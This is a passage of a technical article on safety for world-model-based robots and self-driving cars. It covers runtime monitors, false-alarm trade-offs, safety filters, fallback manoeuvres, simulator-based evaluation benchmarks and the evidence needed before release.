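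Both guarantees require the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Consecutive steps of one recording are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole recordings. The guarantees probably no longer hold when a robot moves from the laboratory to someone's kitchen. They probably also do not hold when a planner searches hundreds of actions for one that passes the check, because the search tends to find hazards with unusually low scores.

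The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Seo and colleagues give a formula for how much the result varies from set to set. With 30 calibration recordings, the intended share of familiar recordings that meet the criterion is 90%, but there is about a 4% chance that it will be below 80%.

Mootz and colleagues' method needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ recorded hazards to limit the miss rate to $\delta$. That means 19 hazards for a limit of 5% and 999 for 0.1%. Real hazards are dangerous to record, so most developers have few recordings.

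### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of its checks on harmless situations raise an alarm, it will raise about 36 false alarms an hour. A car that braked hard for each of them would endanger the people behind it. Two motorcyclists hit Zoox test vehicles from behind after the vehicles braked hard. If the alarms went to a human supervisor instead, and a real danger came up once in 100 hours, the supervisor would get 3,600 false alarms for every real one and would probably stop paying attention.

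To raise only one false alarm in 100 hours, the monitor could be wrong in at most one of every 3.6 million checks. Guaranteeing that rate by the conformal method would take about 3.6 million exchangeable examples. Seo and colleagues' guarantee for the Jenga robot is much looser. The robot's cameras record 15 frames a second, so if the monitor checks each frame, it could flag 1.5 frames a second on a familiar recording without breaking the guarantee, though the real rate may be far lower.

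Waiting for three alarms in a row before acting would reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in three years of continuous operation. The real improvement would be smaller because low sun can dazzle a camera for many consecutive frames. Waiting for the third alarm also takes another 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Uber made the same trade-off in Tempe with a longer delay of one second.

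It is usually better to match the response to the strength of the warning signal. Slowing down gently does little harm if the alarm is false, so engineers can set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for an emergency stop.

### Checking a robot against its own predicted video

Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, built a surprise monitor called FAVOR. It works with a variant of Fast-WAM that predicts video frames while the robot runs and derives 16 actions from them. Normally the robot has no further use for the frames once it has the actions, but FAVOR keeps them for comparison:

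1. After every four actions, the monitor compares the camera images with the frame predicted for that moment.
2. A small network turns the comparison and the executed actions into a score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the robot drops its remaining actions. A vision-language model receives the predicted and real images and writes a short command, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle".
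4. The robot follows this command until the vision-language model judges that the expected situation is restored or the time runs out. It then goes back to its task.

The team trained the scoring network partly on paired simulations of the same situation, one with the planned movements and one with disturbed movements, and partly on whole attempts that had succeeded or failed. This training matters because generated frames contain harmless visual faults. When each threshold was set so that 5% of successful attempts would raise an alarm, a simple pixel comparison caught 67.6% of failed attempts, and the trained monitor caught 97.1%.

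The detection is impressive, but the robot hardly became more successful. The team ran 4,000 attempts on LIBERO and 1,698 on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the scenes and tasks.

| Response to an alarm | Failures on LIBERO | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None (no monitor) | 86 | 72.60% |
| Plan again with the original instruction | 83 | 72.60% |
| Corrective command, without the predicted frame | 79 | 72.53% |
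| Corrective command, with the predicted frame (FAVOR) | 76 | 72.98% |

FAVOR prevented a net 10 of 86 failures on LIBERO. Two independent sets of 4,000 attempts could easily differ that much by chance.

Late alarms may be part of the explanation. The detection figures count an alarm at any point in a failed attempt, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the score may become high only once the error is irreversible. For example, an alarm raised after a mug has fallen to the floor counts as a successful detection, even though it comes too late to prevent the fall.

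False alarms would also outnumber correct ones. With a 5% false-alarm rate and the original 86 failures, the 4,000 attempts would produce about 196 false alarms and 84 correct ones. If the intervention sometimes disrupts good attempts, these false alarms can cancel much of the benefit. All of these experiments ran in simulation with no people in the scene, so we don't know whether the monitor would react to a hand near the gripper.

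### After the alarm

The least disruptive response is to plan again from a new observation. This can help if something blocked the camera for a moment or a movement went slightly wrong. But if the model's predictions are unreliable in that situation, the second plan may be no better than the first. On LIBERO, planning again prevented a net three of the 86 failures.

Slowing down is often a better first step, because it gives the sensors more time and makes a collision less severe. The machine can then still take other actions, such as steering around the problem.

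The machine can also hand control to a person, but the person needs time to take over. Suppose a driver on a motorway needs five seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 150 metres in that time, controlled by software that has just reported a problem. If the driver doesn't respond, the car needs another fallback.

That fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition. For a car, this might mean stopping at the roadside. Mootz and colleagues use a definition from control theory that helps to explain what such a fallback must achieve. Let $x_0$ be the machine's current state and $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_H$ the states it passes through if it follows the fallback for $H$ steps. The current state is recoverable if

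$$x_0, \dots, x_H \notin \mathcal{F} \quad \text{and} \quad x_H \in \mathcal{T}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of failures and $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of states in which the machine can safely remain. Both the way to the resting place and the resting place itself therefore have to be safe, and an immediate stop may fail either test.

A car that brakes to a halt in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. Another driver might come over a crest at 108 km/h and see it 80 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that driver would cover 45 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over the remaining 35 metres would slow them only to about 73 km/h by the time they reached the stopped car. Stopping on the hard shoulder would be safer, but the car may have to cross other lanes to get there, so it needs a way to detect traffic that still works when the main model doesn't.

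*A walking humanoid.* A person or robot in mid-step is often slightly off balance and relies on the next step to avoid a fall. Suppose a humanoid's joints lock when its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor and $x_0 = 2$ centimetres beyond the edge of its foot. If we treat it as a weight on a light pole, it tips by

$$x(t) = x_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $h$ is the height of the centre of mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. After one second the centre of mass is about 27 centimetres beyond the foot, and the robot is falling on whatever is beside it. A safer response is to finish the step, put both feet down and crouch. A separate balance controller that uses joint sensors and gyroscopes could do this even if the camera images made no sense to the world model.

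If a robot arm stops while holding a pan of boiling water, it can keep the pan still until someone comes. But if cutting the power also opens the gripper, an emergency stop will drop the pan. Lowering the pan first would be safer, provided the robot can confirm that nobody's hand is underneath.

### Filters that act before it is too late

A safety filter replaces a command judged unsafe before it reaches the actuators. It must act while a safe alternative still exists, which may be well before anything visibly goes wrong. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end. For a moment the sweets are still in the bag, but the robot can no longer stop them from falling out.

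Their filter looks for this point of no return in the latent space of a world model. The team first trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ on labelled images, so that it gives a negative number for a latent state $z$ in which sweets have spilled and a positive number otherwise. A second network then learns a safety value, which in simplified form is

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The maximum assumes that the robot always takes its safest action, and the minimum records the worst moment that follows. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 for the yanked bag because nothing has spilled yet, but every possible action leads to a state with a value of −1. The value of the current state is then also −1.

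Before each movement, the filter uses the world model to predict the next state. If that state's safety value is above a small margin, the filter allows the command. Otherwise it substitutes the action it rates as safest. In a simulated test, the safety value became negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip, and the blocks had visibly fallen over by step 28.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real Franka arm lifting a bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. A policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled a single sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

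The filter still worked when the team changed the colour of the Skittles bag or put a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent a spill with two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and held sweets of different weights, although with one of them it began to intervene before the sweets fell out. As in the previous section, a change in appearance was easier to handle than a change in physics.

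The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Gaps in the training data can make the filter either too cautious or too permissive. In one simulation, the training data contained no right turns, so the filter classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. The model that predicted the car would jump out of a forbidden zone made the filter too permissive.

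Seo and colleagues' filter addresses that second fault by treating high uncertainty as a kind of failure. In place of $\ell(z)$, it uses

$$\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

where $u$ is the disagreement between the networks, $\epsilon$ is the conformal threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the model predicts a failure or if the disagreement is above the threshold. The safety value therefore steers the robot away from situations that it would be unable to predict, as well as from known dangers.

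The team tested this filter on a real arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 sequences of movements that had brought down the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and in 8% with the new filter. This is strong evidence that the new filter can stop bad movements. The test provides weaker evidence about how often it would interfere with good movements, because every sequence was a bad one. However, the team reports that a person steering the arm could still make the delicate movements the game requires.

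In a simulated task that involved pulling one block out from under another, Seo and colleagues' filter cut failures from 41% to 20% of attempts. But it also replaced 38% of the actions, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

The team then changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. On the original blocks, the filter had cut the failure rate of a policy trained by imitation from 44% to 15%. On the altered blocks, it cut the rate from 58% to 31%, preventing about half of the failures instead of two thirds.

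Seo and colleagues also have the robot halt and ask for help when the filter itself becomes unreliable, meaning that the networks' predictions differ too much even for the substitute action. In their tests, the arm kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. Halting is reasonable for an arm on a table, but a car or a walking robot would need one of the safer stopping manoeuvres described above.

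Mootz and colleagues identify another reason a filter may reject safe actions. If the encoder gives nearly the same latent state to a clear path and a blocked one, the filter can't distinguish them. To measure this, they group recorded latent states and actions by similarity. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 safe actions, and 300 of them are in groups that also contain a hazard. To reject every hazard, a filter that makes one decision per group must also reject at least those 300, which are 30% of the safe actions.

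One study compared three filters in a visual navigation task, each with the same limit on missed hazards. The first used the world model's ordinary latent state, the second used a world model that had also learned from safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The third rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. A model trained to predict the next state may discard details that matter for safety. The separate encoder could recover those details from the image, but it can't recover anything the camera missed.

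### Can a planner guarantee its own safety?

Yann LeCun proposes building safety into the planner. Under his approach, which he calls objective-driven AI, the planner looks for actions that achieve its goal while respecting guardrail objectives that developers set in advance. One way to write this is

$$\min_a\ C(\hat s(a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_i(\hat s(a)) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

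where $\hat s(a)$ is the future that the model predicts for the actions $a$, $C$ is the cost of doing the task badly, and each $G_i$ is a guardrail, such as keeping half a metre away from people. He contrasts this with language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests but which users can sometimes trick into complying. A planner of this kind can't choose a plan that it predicts will break a guardrail, however someone words the request.

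*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger approach that combines a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The main objection to both proposals is that a plan can satisfy a constraint in the model but violate it in reality if the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and its model predicts a distance of 0.8 metres when the real distance will be 0.4. The plan satisfies the guardrail in the model, and a proof of this could be correct, but the robot will still come too close.

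Planner exploitation, described earlier, makes this worse. Suppose 400 of 800 candidate paths pass too close to a worker, and the model wrongly predicts that 1% of these are safe. Four dangerous paths then remain available to the planner, and it will probably choose one of them if the quickest route passes close to the worker.

If engineers know that the model's error in distance is at most 0.4 metres, they can add a safety margin by requiring a predicted distance of 0.9 metres, and the planner will reject the plan in the example. But the robot will then also refuse to pass a person in a corridor when the clearance is only 0.6 metres, even though passing would be safe. Mootz and colleagues cite work showing that a constraint in latent space needs one margin for prediction error and another for situations that the encoder can't tell apart. Calculating either margin requires the true state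 of the world, which a robot in operation doesn't have.

A conservative model can also allow for every physically plausible movement instead of predicting the most likely one. Suppose it assumes that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. A car at 30 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 1.5 seconds to stop, and the pedestrian could move 3 metres in that time. The car would have to slow to about 11 km/h to be sure of stopping before someone 1.5 metres to the side could step into its path. Few passengers would accept that speed beside every busy pavement, and the guarantee would still fail if a child ran out at 4 metres per second.

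One advantage of this approach is that people can examine its assumptions. A regulator can question an assumed maximum walking speed of 2 metres per second more easily than millions of learned numbers. Proofs therefore seem most useful where a few physical facts determine safety, such as whether an arm can reach a worker behind a barrier. They are much less convincing for a kitchen robot, because its model would have to include the people, hot liquids and sharp objects the robot might encounter.

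Another safeguard is to check the plan with sensors and software that are independent of the world model. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that when one system both predicts the future and scores the plan, the two functions can fail together because they share representations and data. A separate distance sensor can stop a robot arm when anything comes near, even if the world model hasn't noticed a person.

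Two systems are rarely fully independent, though. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same obstacle about once in a million. If a tenth of each system's misses have a cause that affects both, such as thick fog, both will miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000, or roughly 100 times as often.

The remaining safeguard is to cap speed and force in the motor controllers, as described earlier. These caps are the most dependable protection against being hit or crushed, because they work even if the model and the sensors are both wrong. They would not stop a robot from handing a knife to a toddler, which would still require a guardrail in the planner and a model that can recognise the toddler.

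## Testing predictions against what really happens

To check a world model's forecast that a certain movement will lift a plum, a tester has to make a gripper perform that movement, with the plum in the same place, and see whether the plum comes up, because nobody can tell by reading the forecast whether it is right. Chatbot and exam answers are easier to check. Anyone who knows the subject can score a chatbot's answer by reading it, and a program can compare an exam answer with a reference solution.

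Engineers also check software written by a language model by running it, but they can rerun the program from the same starting point. A robot's first movement shifts the plum, and a tester can put it back only approximately. A recording also shows the result of only one of the movements a planner compares. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that scoring a model against fixed recordings can't show whether it correctly predicts how the results of two actions differ.

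They also want testers to name the evaluation oracle, their term for the source used to determine what counts as correct. Measurements on real hardware are the most direct, but they are expensive and rarely include dangerous events. A physics simulator can rerun the same starting point any number of times, but it may leave out the same things as the model under test. AI judges can score thousands of videos, but they are models too and make mistakes.

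### Four levels of evidence

Wang and colleagues sort safety evidence into four levels by how close the measurement comes to actual harm. The examples in the table are for an imaginary delivery robot that crosses streets.

| Level | What testers measure | A good result | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Predictions and their stated uncertainty | Forecasts of where pedestrians will be are well calibrated up to three seconds ahead | The planner chooses a path too close to someone |
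| Planning | Which plan the predictions lead to | The planner chooses the path it would choose if it knew the true outcomes | The wheels respond too late |
| Behaviour | What happens when the machine acts | No contact with a pedestrian in 500 crossings | A software update changes the behaviour |
| Operation | Monitoring, recovery and updates over months of use | The robot stops safely after every fault, across several software versions | The robot meets conditions it has never met before |

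A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. For example, a model is calibrated if events it gives a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. Suppose a model predicts a 1% chance that someone will step into the robot's path in each of 10,000 situations, and someone does in 100 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated on average. But if 60 of those 100 cases happened in the 200 situations with a child nearby, the true risk near children was 30%, and a planner that relies on the 1% figure will drive too close to them.

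At the planning level, Wang and colleagues recommend giving the same list of plans to the model and to an independent reference, and then calculating the regret:

$$\text{regret} = U(\tau^*) - U(\hat\tau)$$

$U$ is the value of a plan according to the reference, $\hat\tau$ is the plan that the model ranked first and $\tau^*$ is the best acceptable plan on the list. A regret of zero means that the model's errors didn't make the choice worse. The choice may still be unsafe, because the safest manoeuvre may not have been on the list. Even a safe plan can end in a collision if the command reaches the wheels late.

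A robot's behaviour is more closely tied to harm than its model's predictions are, but a collision count is meaningless without the amount of exposure, such as the number of crossings or hours of operation. The count also needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness, because a robot that stops whenever anyone is in sight will avoid hitting pedestrians but may never complete a delivery. Good behaviour doesn't prove that the model is sound, since a safety filter may have stopped the robot from acting on the model's mistakes.

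Evidence from long-term operation is the scarcest. Wang and colleagues found that most studies test one detector or one software release. Updates can break things that worked before. For example, if a developer replaces the encoder, the old alarm thresholds may not fit the new latent states, even if the new encoder is better on average.

### Real movements replayed in seven models

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with real outcomes at the model level. The team recorded a robot or person picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each world model then received the first camera image and the recorded movements, and generated a video of what would follow. The recordings showed the true outcome of each attempt.

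The benchmark has 335 episodes. People steered an AgiBot G2 robot in 100, steered YAM robot arms in 75, and used their own hands in 100. In the other 60, a trained policy controlled the G2, with the hesitations and corrections typical of policies. The episodes with human operators last about two minutes and contain several attempts each. About 40% of these attempts failed, so a model that always predicted success would often be wrong. These failures really happened, whereas the failing actions in MIRABENCH, described earlier, were altered copies of successful ones.

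Duan and colleagues scored the videos from 0 to 100 in four ways:

- *Physical state correctness:* an AI judge checks whether the predicted scene at the end of an attempt shows what really happened, for example that the green cup is in the gripper.
- *Interaction spatial alignment:* the arms and objects should be where they really were throughout the movement.
- *Key interaction area fidelity:* the picture should match the recording around the arms and objects. The background doesn't count.
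- *Multi-view action coherence:* the robot's arms should be in the right place in all three camera views at once. Only some models produce several views.

The table gives the results for outcomes and positions on the G2 with human operators.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole episode | Position, first 30 s | Position, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
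| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

The models were much better at predicting the arm than the object. In the first 30 seconds, IRASim scored 78.8 for the position of the arm and 29.1 for the position of the object, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Every model had this gap, with robots and with human hands, because the commands almost determine where the arm goes, while the object's path depends on friction and on exactly where the fingers touch it. But safety often depends on the object. In one drawer-pulling example, the predicted arm followed the real one closely and scored 80.8, but the outcome scored 0 because the video showed the drawer open when the real robot had closed it.

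Accuracy also fell as the videos got longer. GE-Sim 2.0's average on the first three scores dropped from 86.1 over the first 10 seconds to 63.4 over 120 seconds, and every other model ended between 26.7 and 35.1. Cosmos 3 was second best for the first minute, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds. The best model for a planner that looks a few seconds ahead may therefore be a poor choice for simulating a whole task.

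GE-Sim 2.0's lead probably depends partly on the robot. Its developers had pretrained it on the G1, a robot similar to the G2. In the first 30 seconds, it led the next-best model by 19.9 points on the G2 but by 6.8 on YAM. Over whole YAM episodes, it scored 49.4 for outcomes, compared with 62.9 for Cosmos 3. Duan and colleagues suggest that GE-Sim 2.0 follows movements well because it receives each commanded position as a mark on the image, but they say their comparison doesn't establish this. Some of these researchers work at Nvidia, which makes Cosmos 3, though the results don't particularly favor that model.

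The scores seem reasonable for comparing models. When 119 people judged 128 pairs of videos, they agreed with the scores in 88% to 93% of their choices. The absolute values are harder to interpret. In a separate check on 40 events, the team replaced the final picture of an attempt with one taken before the relevant change happened. The outcome score fell by only 68% on average, so a picture with the wrong outcome could still earn about a third of the points. Some scores in the thirties may therefore be little better than a model would get by missing the change entirely.

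### Kinds of fault and how often they occur

Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, sorted the mistakes of slightly older models by type. They generated driving and robot scenes with six video models and looked for five kinds of fault:

- *Poor visual quality:* a truck has an impossible shape.
- *Inconsistency over time:* a blue car suddenly appears from behind a truck.
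- *Broken traffic rules:* a truck drives through an intersection while the light is red.
- *Broken physics:* traffic lights float in the air.
- *Ignored instructions:* the user asks the robot to take a red object out of a pot and put it on a burner, but the robot in the video moves only the lid.

AI judges scored each category from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic. The six averages ranged from 2.3 to 2.7. Consistency over time scored lowest, at 1.8 to 2.2, and following instructions scored highest, at 3.0 to 3.2. An average like this doesn't show how many videos lost a pedestrian. Baraldi and colleagues say that human judgement remains more reliable than these AI scores.

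In tests of three robot controllers in physics simulators, physical faults, such as a gripper hitting the table, occurred in 45.5% of tasks with RoboGen, compared with 5% for the policies Octo and RT-1-X. RoboGen uses a language model to break a task into steps and set up the training of a policy for them. The difference is uncertain because RoboGen's rate comes from 5 tasks out of 11, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 17% to 77%. RoboGen also controlled a different robot in a different simulator, which makes the rates harder to compare.

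Many failures were related to the instruction. Octo moved the right object in 47.9% of familiar sub-tasks but only 16% of those with new instructions, and it never put the object in the right place when the instructions were new. RT-1-X did better with new instructions (29.3%) than with familiar ones (16.5%), so novelty alone can't explain the results. Octo and RT-1-X don't predict what will happen next, so their failures show what can go wrong with robot controllers but not how often wrong predictions cause failures. For driving, the team gives examples, including a collision between two simulated cars that were both controlled by the model MILE, but no fault rates.

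### Why the forecast with the smaller error can cause the crash

Baraldi and colleagues point out that the usual measures of forecast accuracy in traffic are unrelated to safety. One common measure is the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the predicted and real positions:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat y_t - y_t \rVert$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, $y_t$ is the real one and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose a driverless car is about to pass a van in the next lane, with 1.6 metres between the van and the car's path. The van then starts to change lanes. Forecast A predicts that the van will stay in its lane. Forecast B predicts the lane change correctly but always places the van 1.5 metres too far forward.

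| Time | Van's real sideways movement | Error of forecast A | Error of forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0 m | 0 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2.0 s | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2.5 s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Average | | 0.9 m | 1.5 m |

Forecast A has the smaller average error, but a car using it keeps its speed and the van runs into the car's side. With forecast B, the car slows down and then follows the van a little more closely than planned.

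Open-loop tests of the car's own driving can mislead in a similar way. Engineers compare the planner's path with the path a person took in a recorded drive. Suppose the planner steers 10 centimetres too far left every second. Each frame comes from the recording, in which the person kept the car in the middle of the lane, so the measured error never exceeds 10 centimetres. In closed loop, the car would be a metre off after ten seconds unless the planner corrected the drift. An open-loop test can also penalise safe driving. If the person steered around a parked van and the planner stopped behind it, the test would count the difference as an error.

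Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ widely. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, described earlier, the version of one planner with the best open-loop collision score crashed in 38.8% of closed-loop tests, while another version crashed in 19.2%.

Closed-loop testing is difficult because something has to respond to the car. On a public road, other people respond, but they can get hurt. In a simulator, the other cars may just follow recorded paths. If the tested car brakes harder than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. A simulator also has to generate camera views from positions that nobody recorded, which a world model can help with.

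### Testing policies in learned simulators

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team carried out one of the largest comparisons between a learned simulator and real robots, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team further trained Veo 2, a video model, on robot recordings until it could predict four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. A policy could then control a two-armed robot in closed loop inside the generated video. The team tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks this way, in 8-second attempts that people judged as successes or failures. It then repeated the tests on real robots in more than 1,600 trials.

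The simulator ranked the eight versions well, and predicted success rose roughly in line with real success. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones. To measure errors in ranking, the team used the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\, |R_i - R_j|\;\mathbf{1}\left[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,\right]$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $n$ is the number of policies. If the simulator ranks eight policies correctly except for swapping two that succeed in 80% and 70% of real trials, each of those two contributes 0.1 and the result is 0.025. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates adds almost nothing to the result.

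The team also used an image editor to change the scenes, then set up the same changes on the real robot. They put a coloured cloth in the background, added small or large soft toys as distractions, or asked the robot to handle an object it had never seen. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least and the new object the most. Its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones. This correlation is encouraging but imprecise, because it rests on only a few kinds of change.

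Other teams report even closer agreement with real robots. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates for six policies correlated at 0.983 over 90 matched sessions. The world model replayed each policy's recorded actions, which may have made the outcomes easier to predict. A robot that has missed a cup often reaches for it again, so the recorded actions can show that the first attempt failed. *RoboWorld* (2026) avoids this by letting eight policies react to the generated images, and its ranking still closely matches a leaderboard based on real robots.

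Predicted success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies really succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of trials and a simulator predicts 30%, 40% and 50%, the correlation is 1. A developer could use this simulator to pick the best policy, but not to establish whether that policy is good enough to release.

The errors don't all go in the same direction. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than in reality, and both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy. But *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a comparison model that rated the three strongest of eight policies 12 to 18 percentage points too low, though its correlation was 0.91. PrimeSim's own model was never off by more than 7 points.

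Overrating weak policies is the most worrying error for safety, because tests should stop those policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) found this error in its baseline model, which showed successful grasps when the gripper had failed. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. However, PrimeSim and DreamTrue used physics simulators as their reference, so their figures measure agreement with another simulation, not with a real robot.

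A simulator can also predict the correct success rate while getting many individual trials wrong. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 of 100 real trials, and the simulator predicts failure for 20 of the successes and success for 20 of the failures. Its predicted success rate is still 50%, but it is wrong about 40 trials and misses 20 failures. Something like this may explain why Ctrl-World did well on one test but not on another. *BWM* (2026) reports that Ctrl-World had the highest correlation of six world models on a test with five policies, at 0.986, while the lowest was 0.483. In WorldOracle, Ctrl-World scored only about 51 for outcomes in the first 30 seconds. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different robots and scoring methods.

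*GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore sets a more demanding goal, that a learned simulator should preserve the policies' risk profile as well as their ranking and success. None of the correlations above measures risk. Two policies that each drop one cup in ten would look identical on these measures, even if one drops it on the table and the other on a person's foot.

When an AI judge scores videos generated by a world model, the judge's mistakes add to the world model's. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) separates the two sources of error by first testing the judge on generated videos and on videos from a physics simulator, where the true outcome is known.

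There is much less public evidence for cars. Waymo (2026) has built a world model on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with lasers. Engineers can change the route, the traffic or the weather and see how the driving software responds. For instance, they can replay a real drive in which the car gave way and check whether it could safely have gone ahead. The model can also generate a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo gives no figure for how well simulated results match those on real roads.

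The British company Wayve says that tests in its world model, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving results, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Wayve also says that GAIA-3 has cut the share of synthetic tests it has to reject to a fifth. This is useful progress, but the rejection rate reflects whether generated scenes are fit for testing, and a car might still behave differently in the real version of a scene.

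Rare events are the best reason to use a learned simulator, but they are also the hardest cases to check. Waymo can compare a simulated left turn with thousands of real ones, but it probably has no recording of an elephant to compare with a simulated one. The best available check may be to leave recordings of some rare events, such as a truck facing the wrong way, out of the training data and see whether the model predicts them correctly.

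### When one model both trains and tests a system

In the Stanford policy brief, Zhang and colleagues warn against using the same world model to train a system and to test it. If the model understates the risk of skidding in the rain, a car that trains in it may learn to drive too fast. The car will then score well when tested in the same model, because it rarely skids there.

The effect is easy to calculate for a bend. A car can take a flat bend of radius $r$ at a speed of up to

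$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between the tyres and the road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the limit is about 67 km/h if $\mu$ is 0.7 and 50 km/h if $\mu$ is 0.4. Suppose the wet road really has a friction of 0.4, but the model has learned 0.7. The car learns to take the bend at 60 km/h, which seems to leave a comfortable margin. It could pass a million simulated tests at that speed and still slide off the road on the first wet day.

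More tests in the same simulator can't reveal a wrong friction value, because every test uses that value. A second simulator helps only if its friction value comes from a different source, such as measurements on wet asphalt. A similar problem arises when one language model grades the answers of another that learned from the same text.

A physical trial avoids this circularity because the friction of a real road doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In this example, one run through a wet bend on a test track would be enough to expose the error. Even when failures are partly random, a few trials can reveal a large error. Suppose a simulator predicts that a policy will succeed 95% of the time, but the policy fails in 4 of 20 real trials. A policy that really succeeded 95% of the time would fail at least that often in less than 2% of such tests, so the simulator probably overestimates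 the success rate. Rare accidents require far more testing, which the next section discusses.

Developers also need physical trials when they use a simulator only to choose between finished policies. Suppose 20 versions of a policy are equally good, and the simulator's error for each has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The version with the highest score will look about 9 points better than it really is, because choosing the highest score favors versions that the simulator overrates, just as a planner tends to choose actions that its model overrates. New trials on a real robot would remove this bias, but rerunning the winner in the same simulated scenes would not.

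Learned simulators are more trustworthy for finding failures than for ruling them out. The Gemini Robotics Team generated scenes with hazards. In one, the robot received a vague request to pick up a bottle when one of the bottles on the table was unsafe to handle. The team then looked for dangerous behaviour in the predicted videos and reproduced examples on real robots. Little is lost if the simulator predicts a danger that doesn't exist, because a real trial exposes the mistake. But if it misses a real danger, nobody has a reason to run the trial.

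Zhang and colleagues want independent people to choose the test conditions as well as carry out the test. A city that buys a self-driving shuttle may have to rely on the manufacturer's simulator, because it contains details of the sensors and known faults that nobody else has. The city then can't easily tell a safe shuttle from one that does well only in conditions the manufacturer picked. It could reduce this problem by choosing some of the physical trials itself, including some on wet bends, and not telling the manufacturer in advance what they are.

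## How much evidence a machine needs before release

A robot that completes 100 trials without a failure may still fail fairly often. If the true failure rate is $p$ per trial and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,

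$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

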